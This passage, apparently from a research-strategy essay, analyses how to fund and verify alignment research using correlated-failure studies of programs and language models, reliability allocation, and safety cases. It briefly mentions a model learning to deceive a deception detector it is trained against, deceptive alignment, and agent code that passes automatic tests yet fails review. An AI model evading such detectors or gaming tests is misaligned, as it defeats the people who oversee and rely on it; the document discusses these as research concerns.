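Software engineers have directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. With three versions this is a 2-of-3 structure, and its safety depends on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases.

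Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults found involved more than one program, and in the early analysis every shared fault affected programs from both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers.

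People can make the same mistakes without copying one another, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to go wrong there. Knight and Leveson also suggested that ordinary testing might catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. Both explanations could apply to alignment research, where separate teams may overlook the same difficulty and publish only work that has passed the same checks.

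The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original task to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the trial cases. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Programs from different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same cases.

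Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. For most groups, it either removed the failures completely or did almost nothing about the shared ones. Of all the groups, 68% never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, which suggests that two members usually shared the same mistake. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

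A broader study found smaller benefits. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

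### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

These results matter more as AI takes over more of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to counter ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Their best methods reduced the behaviour significantly, even in larger models. All the agents were built on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a blind spot in that model could affect the work on all ten behaviours.

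*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research by AI agents may be more correlated than human research, because the agents share training data, training methods and often the model itself. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on exam questions, forecasts and judging tasks, which are easier to score than research.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

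Forecasting allows a rough comparison between AI models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

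Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of examples, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard each example was for weaker models barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

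Two strong models can still make quite independent errors on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, while every pair in a group of eight other models had a correlation above 0.85. But a developer would have to measure the correlation for the task in question.

Even when models' errors overlap, at least one model in a group often has the right answer. In *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), at least one of seven models was right on 99.8% of questions, while the best single model was right on 95.3% and the most popular answer on 88.6%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model and 84.3% for the majority vote. One right answer among many is enough only if somebody can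 recognise it. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its past reliability on similar subjects, the group reached 96.2%, slightly better than its best member.

### When a weaker but different approach is worth more

If one advance is enough, a new project matters only when all the others fail, so it should be judged by its chance of success in that case. For a project that shares a premise with the others, this chance falls quickly, because each failure makes the premise less likely to be true. In the shared-premise example, it falls from 30% to 17% after one failure and to 0.6% after five. An unrelated project's chance stays the same. A funder who already supports five similar projects should therefore prefer an unrelated one with a 1% chance of success to a sixth similar one, even though the sixth has a 30% chance overall.

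This advice changes when success needs three advances. Suppose ten similar projects are under way. Adding an unrelated project with a 30% chance of success raises the chance of overall success by 0.0016, half as much as adding an eleventh similar project (0.0032). If the premise the similar projects share is false, one unrelated project can supply only one of the three advances. But adding three unrelated projects raises the chance by 0.017, compared with 0.005 for three more similar ones. Different approaches may therefore need to come in groups large enough to succeed by themselves.

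When success needs still more advances, variety can be a mistake. Splitting ten projects equally between two independent premises, each with a 50% chance of being true, has these effects:

| Advances needed (k) | Ten projects on one premise | Five on each of two premises | Two premises, second group weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

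In the last column, each project in the second group has a 20% chance overall instead of 30%. This lower chance hardly matters at k = 1. At k = 3 it cancels the benefit of variety, and at k = 5 the funder would have done better with every project on one premise. The table also assumes that advances from the two groups can work together, which is less likely when their premises are very different.

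Hossain and colleagues' results provide some evidence for combining strong and weak models as judges. Six leading models averaged 89% accuracy on one set of examples and were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Adding five much weaker models, which averaged 66%, raised the effective number to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. On a second set, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. But on the first set, the three best models voting alone reached 93.3%, so extra independence does not always make up for lower quality.

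It can be hard to tell which approaches are really different. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much 38 models differed in the meaning of their answers to open-ended questions and in the patterns in their text. They then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Differences in meaning barely predicted shared errors, but pairs with the most different text patterns shared about half as many errors beyond chance as pairs with the most similar ones. The link was modest, and nobody has shown that choosing models this way makes a group more reliable. Still, two research agendas can also reach different conclusions while relying on the same doubtful assumption, so a funder should compare their assumptions as well as their conclusions.

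## If discovery, verification and adoption are all needed, where should effort go?

A funder who picks good research projects has solved only part of the problem if somebody must also verify the results and developers must then adopt them. These three stages sit in series, so the chance of overall success is a product:

P(success) = D × V × A.

D is the chance that somebody makes the discovery, V is the chance that verification succeeds after the discovery, and A is the chance that enough developers adopt the technique after verification. Each stage can still have its own structure.

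When the overall chance of success is the product of each stage's chance, it rises in proportion to the relative gain at any one stage. A gain of ten percentage points therefore doubles the overall chance if it raises a stage from 0.1 to 0.2, but adds only an eighth if it raises a stage from 0.8 to 0.9.

### Equal proportional gains

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget and spends d on discovery, v on verification and a on adoption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

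ln P = ln D(d) + ln V(v) + ln A(a).

Now move a small amount ε from verification to discovery. This changes ln P by about

ε × (D′/D − V′/V),

where D′ is the rate at which D rises with spending. If the bracket is positive, the move helps. If it is negative, the opposite move helps. The funder can stop only when D′/D, V′/V and A′/A are all equal, which means that the last unit of money raises the logarithm of each stage's chance by the same amount. In other words, it buys the same percentage improvement wherever it goes.

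The rule finds the best split only if each stage's percentage improvement shrinks as the stage gets more money. A stage that needs several advances can meet this condition even while each added project is worth more than the last, because percentage gains start falling before absolute gains do. If a stage needs three advances and each project has a 20% chance, the fourth project multiplies the stage's chance by 3.4, the fifth by 2.1 and the sixth by 1.7. Bien applied the rule only beyond the point where absolute gains stop rising, which is stricter than necessary. The difficulty comes before the third project, when the stage has no chance of success and the chance of overall success is therefore zero. A funder must be able to afford the minimum in every stage before fine-tuning any of them.

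### Kettelle's four stages

Engineers faced this problem when deciding how many spare parts to buy for each section of a machine. Kettelle (1962), in *Least-Cost Allocations of Reliability Investment*, gave an example with four stages in series. Each stage needs one working component, and the designer can install several in parallel. The components for the four stages cost 1.2, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.5 units, and they work with probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85. The goal is to find the cheapest design that works at least 99% of the time.

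Bien describes a simple way to answer such questions, called balancing sensitivities:

1. Give each stage just enough components to meet the overall target by itself. It will need at least that many, because a series system is never more reliable than its weakest stage.
2. For each stage, work out how much one more component would improve overall reliability, and divide by the component's cost.
3. Add a component to the stage with the highest figure.
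4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the design meets the target or the money runs out.

In Kettelle's example, the starting design has 3, 4, 4 and 3 components in its four stages. The last four columns of the table show, for each stage, the percentage improvement in overall reliability per unit of cost from adding one component there.

| Design | Cost | Reliability | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
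|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-4-4-3 | 39.9 | 0.977 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 4-4-4-3 | 41.1 | 0.983 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 4-5-4-3 | 43.4 | 0.989 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5-5-4-3 | 44.6 | 0.990 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The method adds a component to stage 1, then to stage 2, then to stage 1 again, and reaches the target at a cost of 44.6, the lowest possible. Kettelle found this answer by a longer method that excludes only designs that another design beats on both cost and reliability. He applied this test to combinations of the first two stages, did the same for the other two, and then combined the two shortlists. He reported that problems with up to eight stages typically took a few hours by hand.

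The quicker method, balancing sensitivities, can miss the best design for a particular budget. With 42.5 units to spend, a 5-4-4-3 design costs 42.3 and is 98.4% reliable. But the method skips that design, going straight from 4-4-4-3 to 4-5-4-3, which is over budget. This lowers reliability by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Bien extended the method to stages with k-of-n structures, which work when at least k of their n components work. In his example, the four stages need at least three, two, one and four working components, and the chance that each component works is 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. The cheapest design with an overall reliability above 0.9 has 9, 5, 2 and 14 components. He also accounted for both price and weight by repeating the calculation and varying how much each counted. A research funder could do the same with money and experienced researchers' time.

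Bien's calculation would cause trouble in research because the sensitivities in his worked table are plain increases in each stage's reliability rather than proportional gains. The difference hardly matters when every stage is already at least 90% reliable. But suppose one unit of money could raise discovery from 0.10 to 0.13 or adoption from 0.80 to 0.85. The plain increase is larger for adoption, but the proportional gain is 30% for discovery and only about 6% for adoption.

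### Twenty units for three stages

Suppose we divide a research budget of 20 units between discovery, verification and adoption. Each unit spent on discovery funds one project with a 10% chance of success, and only one project needs to succeed. Verification succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−v/3) if we spend v units on it, and adoption succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a/4) if we spend a units on it. The numbers are invented, but the shapes of the curves are reasonable, since each stage improves quickly at first and then more slowly.

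A funder who sees the problem mainly as a search for a breakthrough might spend 16 units on discovery and two each on verification and adoption. The chance of discovery is then 0.81, but the chance of verification is only 0.49 and that of adoption 0.39, so the chance of overall success is 16%. The best split in whole units is nine on discovery, five on verification and six on adoption. The three chances are then 0.61, 0.81 and 0.78, and the chance of overall success more than doubles to 39%.

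The first split, 16-2-2, puts too much into discovery. One more unit would raise the chance of overall success by 2% in relative terms if it went to discovery, 30% if it went to verification and 34% if it went to adoption. At 9-5-6, one more unit would raise it by between 6% and 7% in any of the three areas.

Small mistakes in dividing the money only slightly reduce the chance of success. An almost even split, 7-7-6, gives a 37% chance. A funder who knows these curves only roughly can therefore still do well, as long as they don't severely underfund any stage.

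The best split also leaves some stages more likely to fail than others. For curves like these, let s be the amount of money that removes 63% of a stage's remaining chance of failure, which is about 9.5 units for discovery, 3 for verification and 4 for adoption. At the best split, each stage's odds of failure (its chance of failing divided by its chance of succeeding) are proportional to s, so the stage that is most expensive to improve should remain the most likely to fail. Kettelle used a similar rule for highly reliable systems, in which the chances of failure themselves are nearly proportional to s.

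His rule came from adding the stages' chances of failure, which is very accurate when they are small. If they add up to 1%, the error is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In the 9-5-6 split they add up to 80%, but the real chance of failure is 61%, so research funders should multiply the stages' chances of success instead.

### When more long shots pay

The next table changes one assumption at a time and finds the best split again.

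| Change | Discovery | Verification | Adoption | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 6 | 39% |
| Each attempt has a 5% chance | 9 | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Each attempt has a 30% chance | 6 | 6 | 8 | 66% |
| All attempts share a doubtful premise | 7 | 6 | 7 | 28% |
| Discovery needs three successes | 13 | 3 | 4 | 5% |
| Verification costs a third as much | 10 | 3 | 7 | 51% |
| Five developers must all adopt | 6 | 4 | 10 | 22% |
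| The budget is 40 units | 20 | 9 | 11 | 78% |

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the second row, where discovery is twice as hard but the best split is the same. A tenth attempt makes a discovery 6% more likely if each attempt has a 10% chance, 9% more likely if each has a 5% chance, and at most about 11% more likely at any lower chance. A lower chance per attempt makes the whole programme less likely to succeed, but doesn't make another attempt much more useful relative to spending on the other stages. Even if the chance were almost zero, discovery should get only about 10.4 of the 20 units. Believing that alignment is extremely difficult is therefore not enough on its own to justify spending nearly all the money on the search for a solution.

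Needing several discoveries is a better reason for more attempts. When three successes are needed, a tenth attempt raises the discovery stage's chance of success by about a third, compared with 6% when one is enough. A funder who kept the 9-5-6 split would have a 3.3% chance of overall success. The right split, 13-3-4, would raise that to 5.3%, which is still poor but more than one and a half times as high.

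In the row with a doubtful premise, the premise has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and otherwise all of them fail. Each attempt still has a 10% chance overall, but extra attempts are worth less because no number of them can succeed if the premise is false. The money does more good in the other stages, unless the funder can find attempts that rest on a different premise.

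In the adoption row, the formula gives one developer's chance of adopting, and success requires five developers to adopt independently. Half the budget then goes to adoption. The number of long shots worth funding depends heavily on whether every developer must adopt a safety technique for it to work.

What others are funding matters just as much. Suppose other funders already provide five units for discovery, eight for verification and eight for adoption. One more unit would increase the chance of success by 14% in relative terms if spent on discovery, compared with 2% for verification and 3% for adoption. A small funder should therefore spend everything on discovery. If the others had instead provided 16 units for discovery and two each for verification and adoption, the same funder should spend nothing on discovery.

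### Paying for the stages in order

So far the funder has divided the whole budget in advance. But money for verification and adoption is useless until there is a discovery, so it may be better to hold it back. If the funder can instead pay for one attempt at a time, stop at the first success, and divide whatever is left between verification and adoption, the chance of overall success rises from 39% to 57%. An early discovery leaves plenty of money for the later stages, and if the first nine attempts fail, the funder can keep trying.

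This may take too long, because each attempt has to finish before the next begins. If there is time for only two rounds, the best plan is to make six attempts at once and, if they all fail, six more, which gives a 47% chance. With one round, the chance is 39% again. Flexibility is therefore worth less when there is less time, so people who expect transformative AI very soon should worry more about getting the split right in advance.

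Holding money back also works only if the funder can buy verification and adoption as soon as they are needed. A testing laboratory takes time to hire staff and build tools, and developers may take years to trust it. If the later stages need long preparation, the funder has to start paying for them before knowing whether there will be anything to verify. Some of that spending will look wasteful afterwards, even if it was a reasonable precaution.

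### Complete agendas and interchangeable parts

Discovery can also have several parts that must all work. Suppose a safe training method needs three components, and researchers make four attempts at each, every one with an independent 50% chance of success. The twelve attempts could belong to four separate research agendas, each with its own version of all three components. Alternatively, any successful version of one component could work with any successful version of the others.

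One complete agenda succeeds with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ = 0.41.

With interchangeable parts, each component needs just one success among its four attempts, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. The chance that all three components succeed is

(1 − 0.5⁴)³ = 0.82.

The same research has twice the chance of success if agendas can combine their components. When they work separately, one agenda may solve the first two problems and another the third, leaving neither with a working method although together they have solved all three. Four versions of each of three components can form 64 designs, and the separate agendas use only four of those.

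Udwadia (1981), in *A Note on the Reliability of Redundant Systems*, proved, like Huseby and Dahl, that spare parts do at least as well as spare whole systems, and described the process as cannibalisation, in which engineers take parts from several copies of a machine to keep one running. The advantage can be very large:

| Attempts at each component | Complete agendas | Interchangeable parts |
|---|---|---|
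| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

It would take about thirteen complete agendas, or 39 attempts, to match the twelve interchangeable attempts. The gap also grows with the number of components. If a method needed ten, four complete agendas would have a 0.4% chance of success, compared with 52% if their parts were interchangeable.

These figures give a rough idea of how much to spend on making parts fit together. Two interchangeable attempts at each component have a slightly better chance of success (0.42) than four complete agendas (0.41). A funder could therefore spend half the money on common tools, shared test models and agreed ways of connecting different teams' work without lowering the chance of success. If this work took a quarter of the money, leaving three attempts at each component, the chance would be 0.67.

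Parts from different agendas may fit together only some of the time. With four attempts at each component, there is a 0.41 chance that some agenda succeeds on its own, and a further 0.41 chance that the necessary parts exist but are spread across different agendas. If those parts have an even chance of fitting together, the overall chance of success is 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.62.

### When alignment techniques cannot be recombined

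Udwadia's proof assumes that a part can replace its counterpart in any copy of the machine. This is natural for identical machines, but alignment agendas often differ because researchers disagree about what kind of machine to build. For instance, debate would develop a model's abilities and alignment together, so a technique that corrects a finished model might need major changes before it could be used with debate.

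Some components have no counterpart in another agenda. For example, a method for giving an AI good goals is of little use for Scientist AI, which has no goals. The three-component calculation doesn't apply here because the agendas divide the problem differently, so one agenda's second component doesn't do the same job as another's.

Two techniques can also undermine each other when combined. Suppose one team builds a detector for deception inside a model, and another trains the model whenever the detector goes off. The model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in a way the detector misses. Each technique could work well alone while the combination fails, so every new combination may need its own checks, even if its parts have already been verified. Recombining techniques therefore raises the chance of discovery but can also add to the work of verification.

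If agendas are separate, it matters who works on what. Derman and colleagues studied how to assemble several systems from parts of varying quality, when a system works only if every part does. Putting the best parts of each type together in one system, the second-best in another, and so on maximises both the average number of working systems and the chance of having at least one.

Suppose two rival agendas each need three components, and each component has a strong team with a 90% chance of success and a weak team with a 30% chance. If the agendas can't share components, putting all the strong teams on one agenda gives a 74% chance that at least one agenda succeeds. Spreading talent more evenly, by swapping the two teams for one component, lowers that to 30%. If the agendas can share components, the chance is 80% however the teams are arranged. Concentrating the strong teams therefore recovers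 most of the chance of success lost when agendas can't share components, provided the funder can tell which teams are strong.

### When AI makes attempts cheaper

AI could upset any of these splits by making one stage take much less effort than the others. The best evidence on how fast this is happening comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

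The earlier pace is the one from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. The estimated acceleration depends on the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

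Doubling progress takes much more than double the research labour because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, doubling progress takes roughly four to nine times as much labour at first, and more later as the easy ideas run out. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

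Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, agrees that ideas and experiments limit each other, but draws a different conclusion about the cause. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for them. Counting that extra computing power separately, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The calculation uses a model in which progress is proportional to

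(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

In this model, ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a stricter limit, in which faster coding cannot make up for slow work elsewhere. If coding used to take half the time and becomes instantaneous, output can at most double. Others at METR disagree with his analysis.

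These figures describe research that makes AI more capable. There is no similar estimate for safety research, but the same limits would apply to it. The next table returns to the 20-unit budget and assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for each discovery attempt but not for the other stages.

| Attempts per unit of money | Best split | Attempts made | Chance of success | Chance if the split stays 9-5-6 |
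|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-5-6 | 9 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 7-6-7 | 14 | 55% | 54% |
| 3.5 | 6-6-8 | 21 | 67% | 61% |
| 10 | 3-8-9 | 30 | 80% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 0-9-11 | Unlimited | 89% | 63% |

As attempts become cheaper, the funder should make more of them but spend less on them in total. When one unit of money buys ten attempts, the funder should spend three of its 20 units on 30 long shots and the other 17 on verification and adoption. If the funder keeps the original split, even free and unlimited discovery cannot raise the chance of success above 63%, because verification and adoption still limit it.

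If AI also halved the cost of verification and adoption, the effect would be the same as doubling the budget, and discovery should get half the money. The best split therefore depends on which stages AI speeds up most. There are good reasons to expect discovery attempts to speed up first, at least the parts that involve writing code and trying variations. However, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers that a computer can score immediately, and many alignment questions can't be scored this way.

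In an earlier experiment, METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, and its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved enormously since then, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a person has to examine every promising result, ten times as many attempts could require ten times as much checking, and the 20-unit model would then understate how much effort should go to verification.

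Faster progress also means that a funder who planned to wait for each result before paying for the next may have time for only one or two rounds before much more capable systems arrive. AI may speed up discovery enough that the funder can still fit in as many rounds of it. But developers still need time to change how they train their models, and no amount of funding can produce years of experience with a safety technique in a few weeks.

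## How can a discovery be verified before anyone relies on it?

A discovery helps only if somebody can tell that it works. Suppose 100 research projects each have a 2% chance of producing a safety technique that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. But if nobody can tell the good techniques from the bad ones, a developer has to pick one at random, and the chance of picking a good one is 2%, the same as if there had been only one project.

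A false discovery can be worse than none, because a developer who trusts a technique that doesn't work may stop looking for a better one, relax other safeguards, or build a more powerful system than they otherwise would. Suppose relying on a good technique brings a benefit B and relying on a bad one does harm H. Relying on a technique is worthwhile only if the chance that it works is above H/(B + H). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the developer should be more than 90% sure.

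### When most passes are false

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate techniques work, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It passes 18 good candidates and 49 bad ones, so only about 27% of the techniques that pass actually work. Most passes are wrong even though the test classifies about 95% of candidates correctly, because bad candidates far outnumber good ones.

Before the test, the odds that a candidate works are 1 to 49. A good candidate is 18 times as likely to pass as a bad one (0.90/0.05), so a pass raises the odds to 18 to 49. Passing a second, independent test multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 49, or a chance of about 87%. But only about 16 of the 20 good candidates pass both tests.

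The next table uses the same 100 projects. The developer picks at random from the techniques that pass every test, and relies on none if no technique passes.

| Tests to pass | Relies on a good technique | Relies on a bad one | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 4 | 73% | 0.03% | 27% |

Adding verification tests makes success more likely, up to a total of three. A fourth test makes success slightly less likely because it rejects more good techniques, but it also makes false discoveries much rarer. The fourth test is worth adding if a false discovery does more than about five and a half times as much harm as a real one does good.

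A k-of-n rule accepts candidates that pass at least k of n tests. If they must pass at least three out of four, 95% of the good candidates get through, and 98% of those that get through are good. Both percentages are higher than when candidates must pass two tests out of two, though the three-out-of-four rule takes more testing.

How strict verification should be depends on how many candidates work to begin with. Here is the share of passes that are real, using the same test and requiring candidates to pass every time:

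| Chance that a candidate works | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 62% | 97% |

A portfolio with more long shots therefore needs stricter verification, but the extra tests can be limited to the long shots. Suppose a funder has ten ordinary projects with a 30% chance each and 40 long shots with a 2% chance each. After one test, only 60% of the passes are real, and long shots account for 85% of the false passes. Retesting the long shots that passed raises the share of real passes to 88% and takes, on average, fewer than three extra tests.

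A good result is more credible if the project was likely to clear the quality bar, and a long shot is sometimes more likely to clear it than a dependable project. In the earlier example with a bar of 60, a long shot cleared it 23% of the time and a dependable project only 2.3% of the time. Suppose a measurement of quality has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, and one project of each type scores 70. The chance that the project's true quality is above 60 is then 71% for the long shot but only 9% for the dependable project. An excellent result from a project that was very unlikely to produce one is therefore probably a mistake, even if the project is conventional.

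### Which alignment research is easiest to check?

In these examples, researchers know how often their test passes a bad technique. For much alignment research they don't, and some types of work are far harder to check than others. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith divides fields by how people evaluate work in them.

Discoveries are easiest to verify in "number go up" fields, where one measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text, shows whether the work has succeeded. Some alignment work is like this, including reducing how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks.

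Work in most sciences is harder to evaluate because researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they can't decide either from a single number. But they can test an interpretation by using it to make new predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating this type of work because experiments correct their mistakes and formal methods such as mathematics let them check an argument step by step. He puts a lot of alignment research in this group and expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics.

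Conceptual research is the hardest to check. It includes theories of what an agent is, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and overall strategies for making it safe. People can only think and argue about such work, without an experiment to settle who is right. Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating it fairly weak, since disagreements in philosophy and politics can last for generations.

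Weak checks are a serious problem when good ideas are rare. Suppose an expert approves 70% of good conceptual proposals and 30% of bad ones. If 2% of proposals are good, one expert's approval raises the chance that a proposal is good to only about 5%. To raise it above 87%, seven independent experts would all have to approve, and a rule that strict would reject 92% of the good proposals. Experts who trained together or read the same papers are unlikely to be independent. The neglected theoretical agendas that look most attractive if alignment is extremely hard may therefore be both unlikely to succeed and hard to verify if they do.

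Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, because people can check it, and then using it to improve the methods for checking everything else. One such method is *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people evaluate work, for instance by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. Nobody knows the limits of this method. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new string theory result, even if someone split the job into small tasks and let them listen to AIs debating it.

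He is cautiously optimistic that a trustworthy automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but he expects safe superintelligence to require some. Untestable ideas can also become testable. Deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share people's goals, was mostly theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test parts of it.

People also judge work partly by who produced it. Carlsmith points out that researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, but less evidence that an AI is. If they cannot trust the process, they have to examine the result more carefully.

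Verification is much easier when the result alone is enough, as it is with computer-checked proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it takes little time or computation. Suppose a checker accepts every sound proof and one in a million unsound ones. Even if only one attempt in a thousand is sound, 99.9% of the accepted proofs will be sound. This makes it easy to verify attempts that were unlikely to succeed, whether or not their author is honest or competent.

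Even with a formal proof, someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what people intended. A developer can state precisely that a program must never write to certain files, and may be able to prove that it never will. But there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI to share people's goals, so a proof cannot yet settle the central question of alignment. Formal methods may be more useful for the software that contains and monitors an AI.

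### How a safety case fits together

If no single test can settle whether a system is safe, a developer must combine several types of evidence. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a *safety case*, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence. The argument starts with an overall claim, such as that a model is safe enough to use inside the company. The developer divides this into smaller claims that must all hold, and supports each with one or more lines of evidence. In a block diagram, the claims would be in series, and the lines of evidence for a single claim would be in parallel.

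It is hard to be highly confident in a safety case when several claims must all be true. If a safety case needs eight claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 66%. If the claims depend on one another, that chance could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. To be 99% sure that eight independent claims are all true, the developer must be almost 99.9% sure of each.

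*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, assuming that its claims were independent and that all of them had to be true. It concludes that high confidence would probably be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case. It suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a general method for calculating confidence from the way a safety case divides its claims.

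Doubt about an argument also limits how low a risk it can establish. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that it is rarely possible to be certain that a safety claim is true. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that a system will fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and knows nothing about what happens if that is wrong. In the worst case, the system would then fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as 5.1%. Claiming at most one failure in a million, with the same 95% confidence, would only reduce this to 5.0%. The developer would do better to look for evidence that reduces the 5% doubt.

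Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses a similar structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, but not all of them have to hold separately. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely, and another is that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. If the chance of such misalignment were 3%, and safeguards failed to contain it 40% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe from this cause would be 1.2%. The claim that Anthropic has considered the right threats is in series with the rest, because a threat that nobody thought of could make all the other claims irrelevant.

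The first claim, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four sub-claims. They draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its work on adversarially designed training processes, the particular training that the models received, and the results of alignment tests. Four lines of evidence are much better than one if they can fail separately, but the extra ones may add little if they all share a weakness.

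### Arguments with two legs

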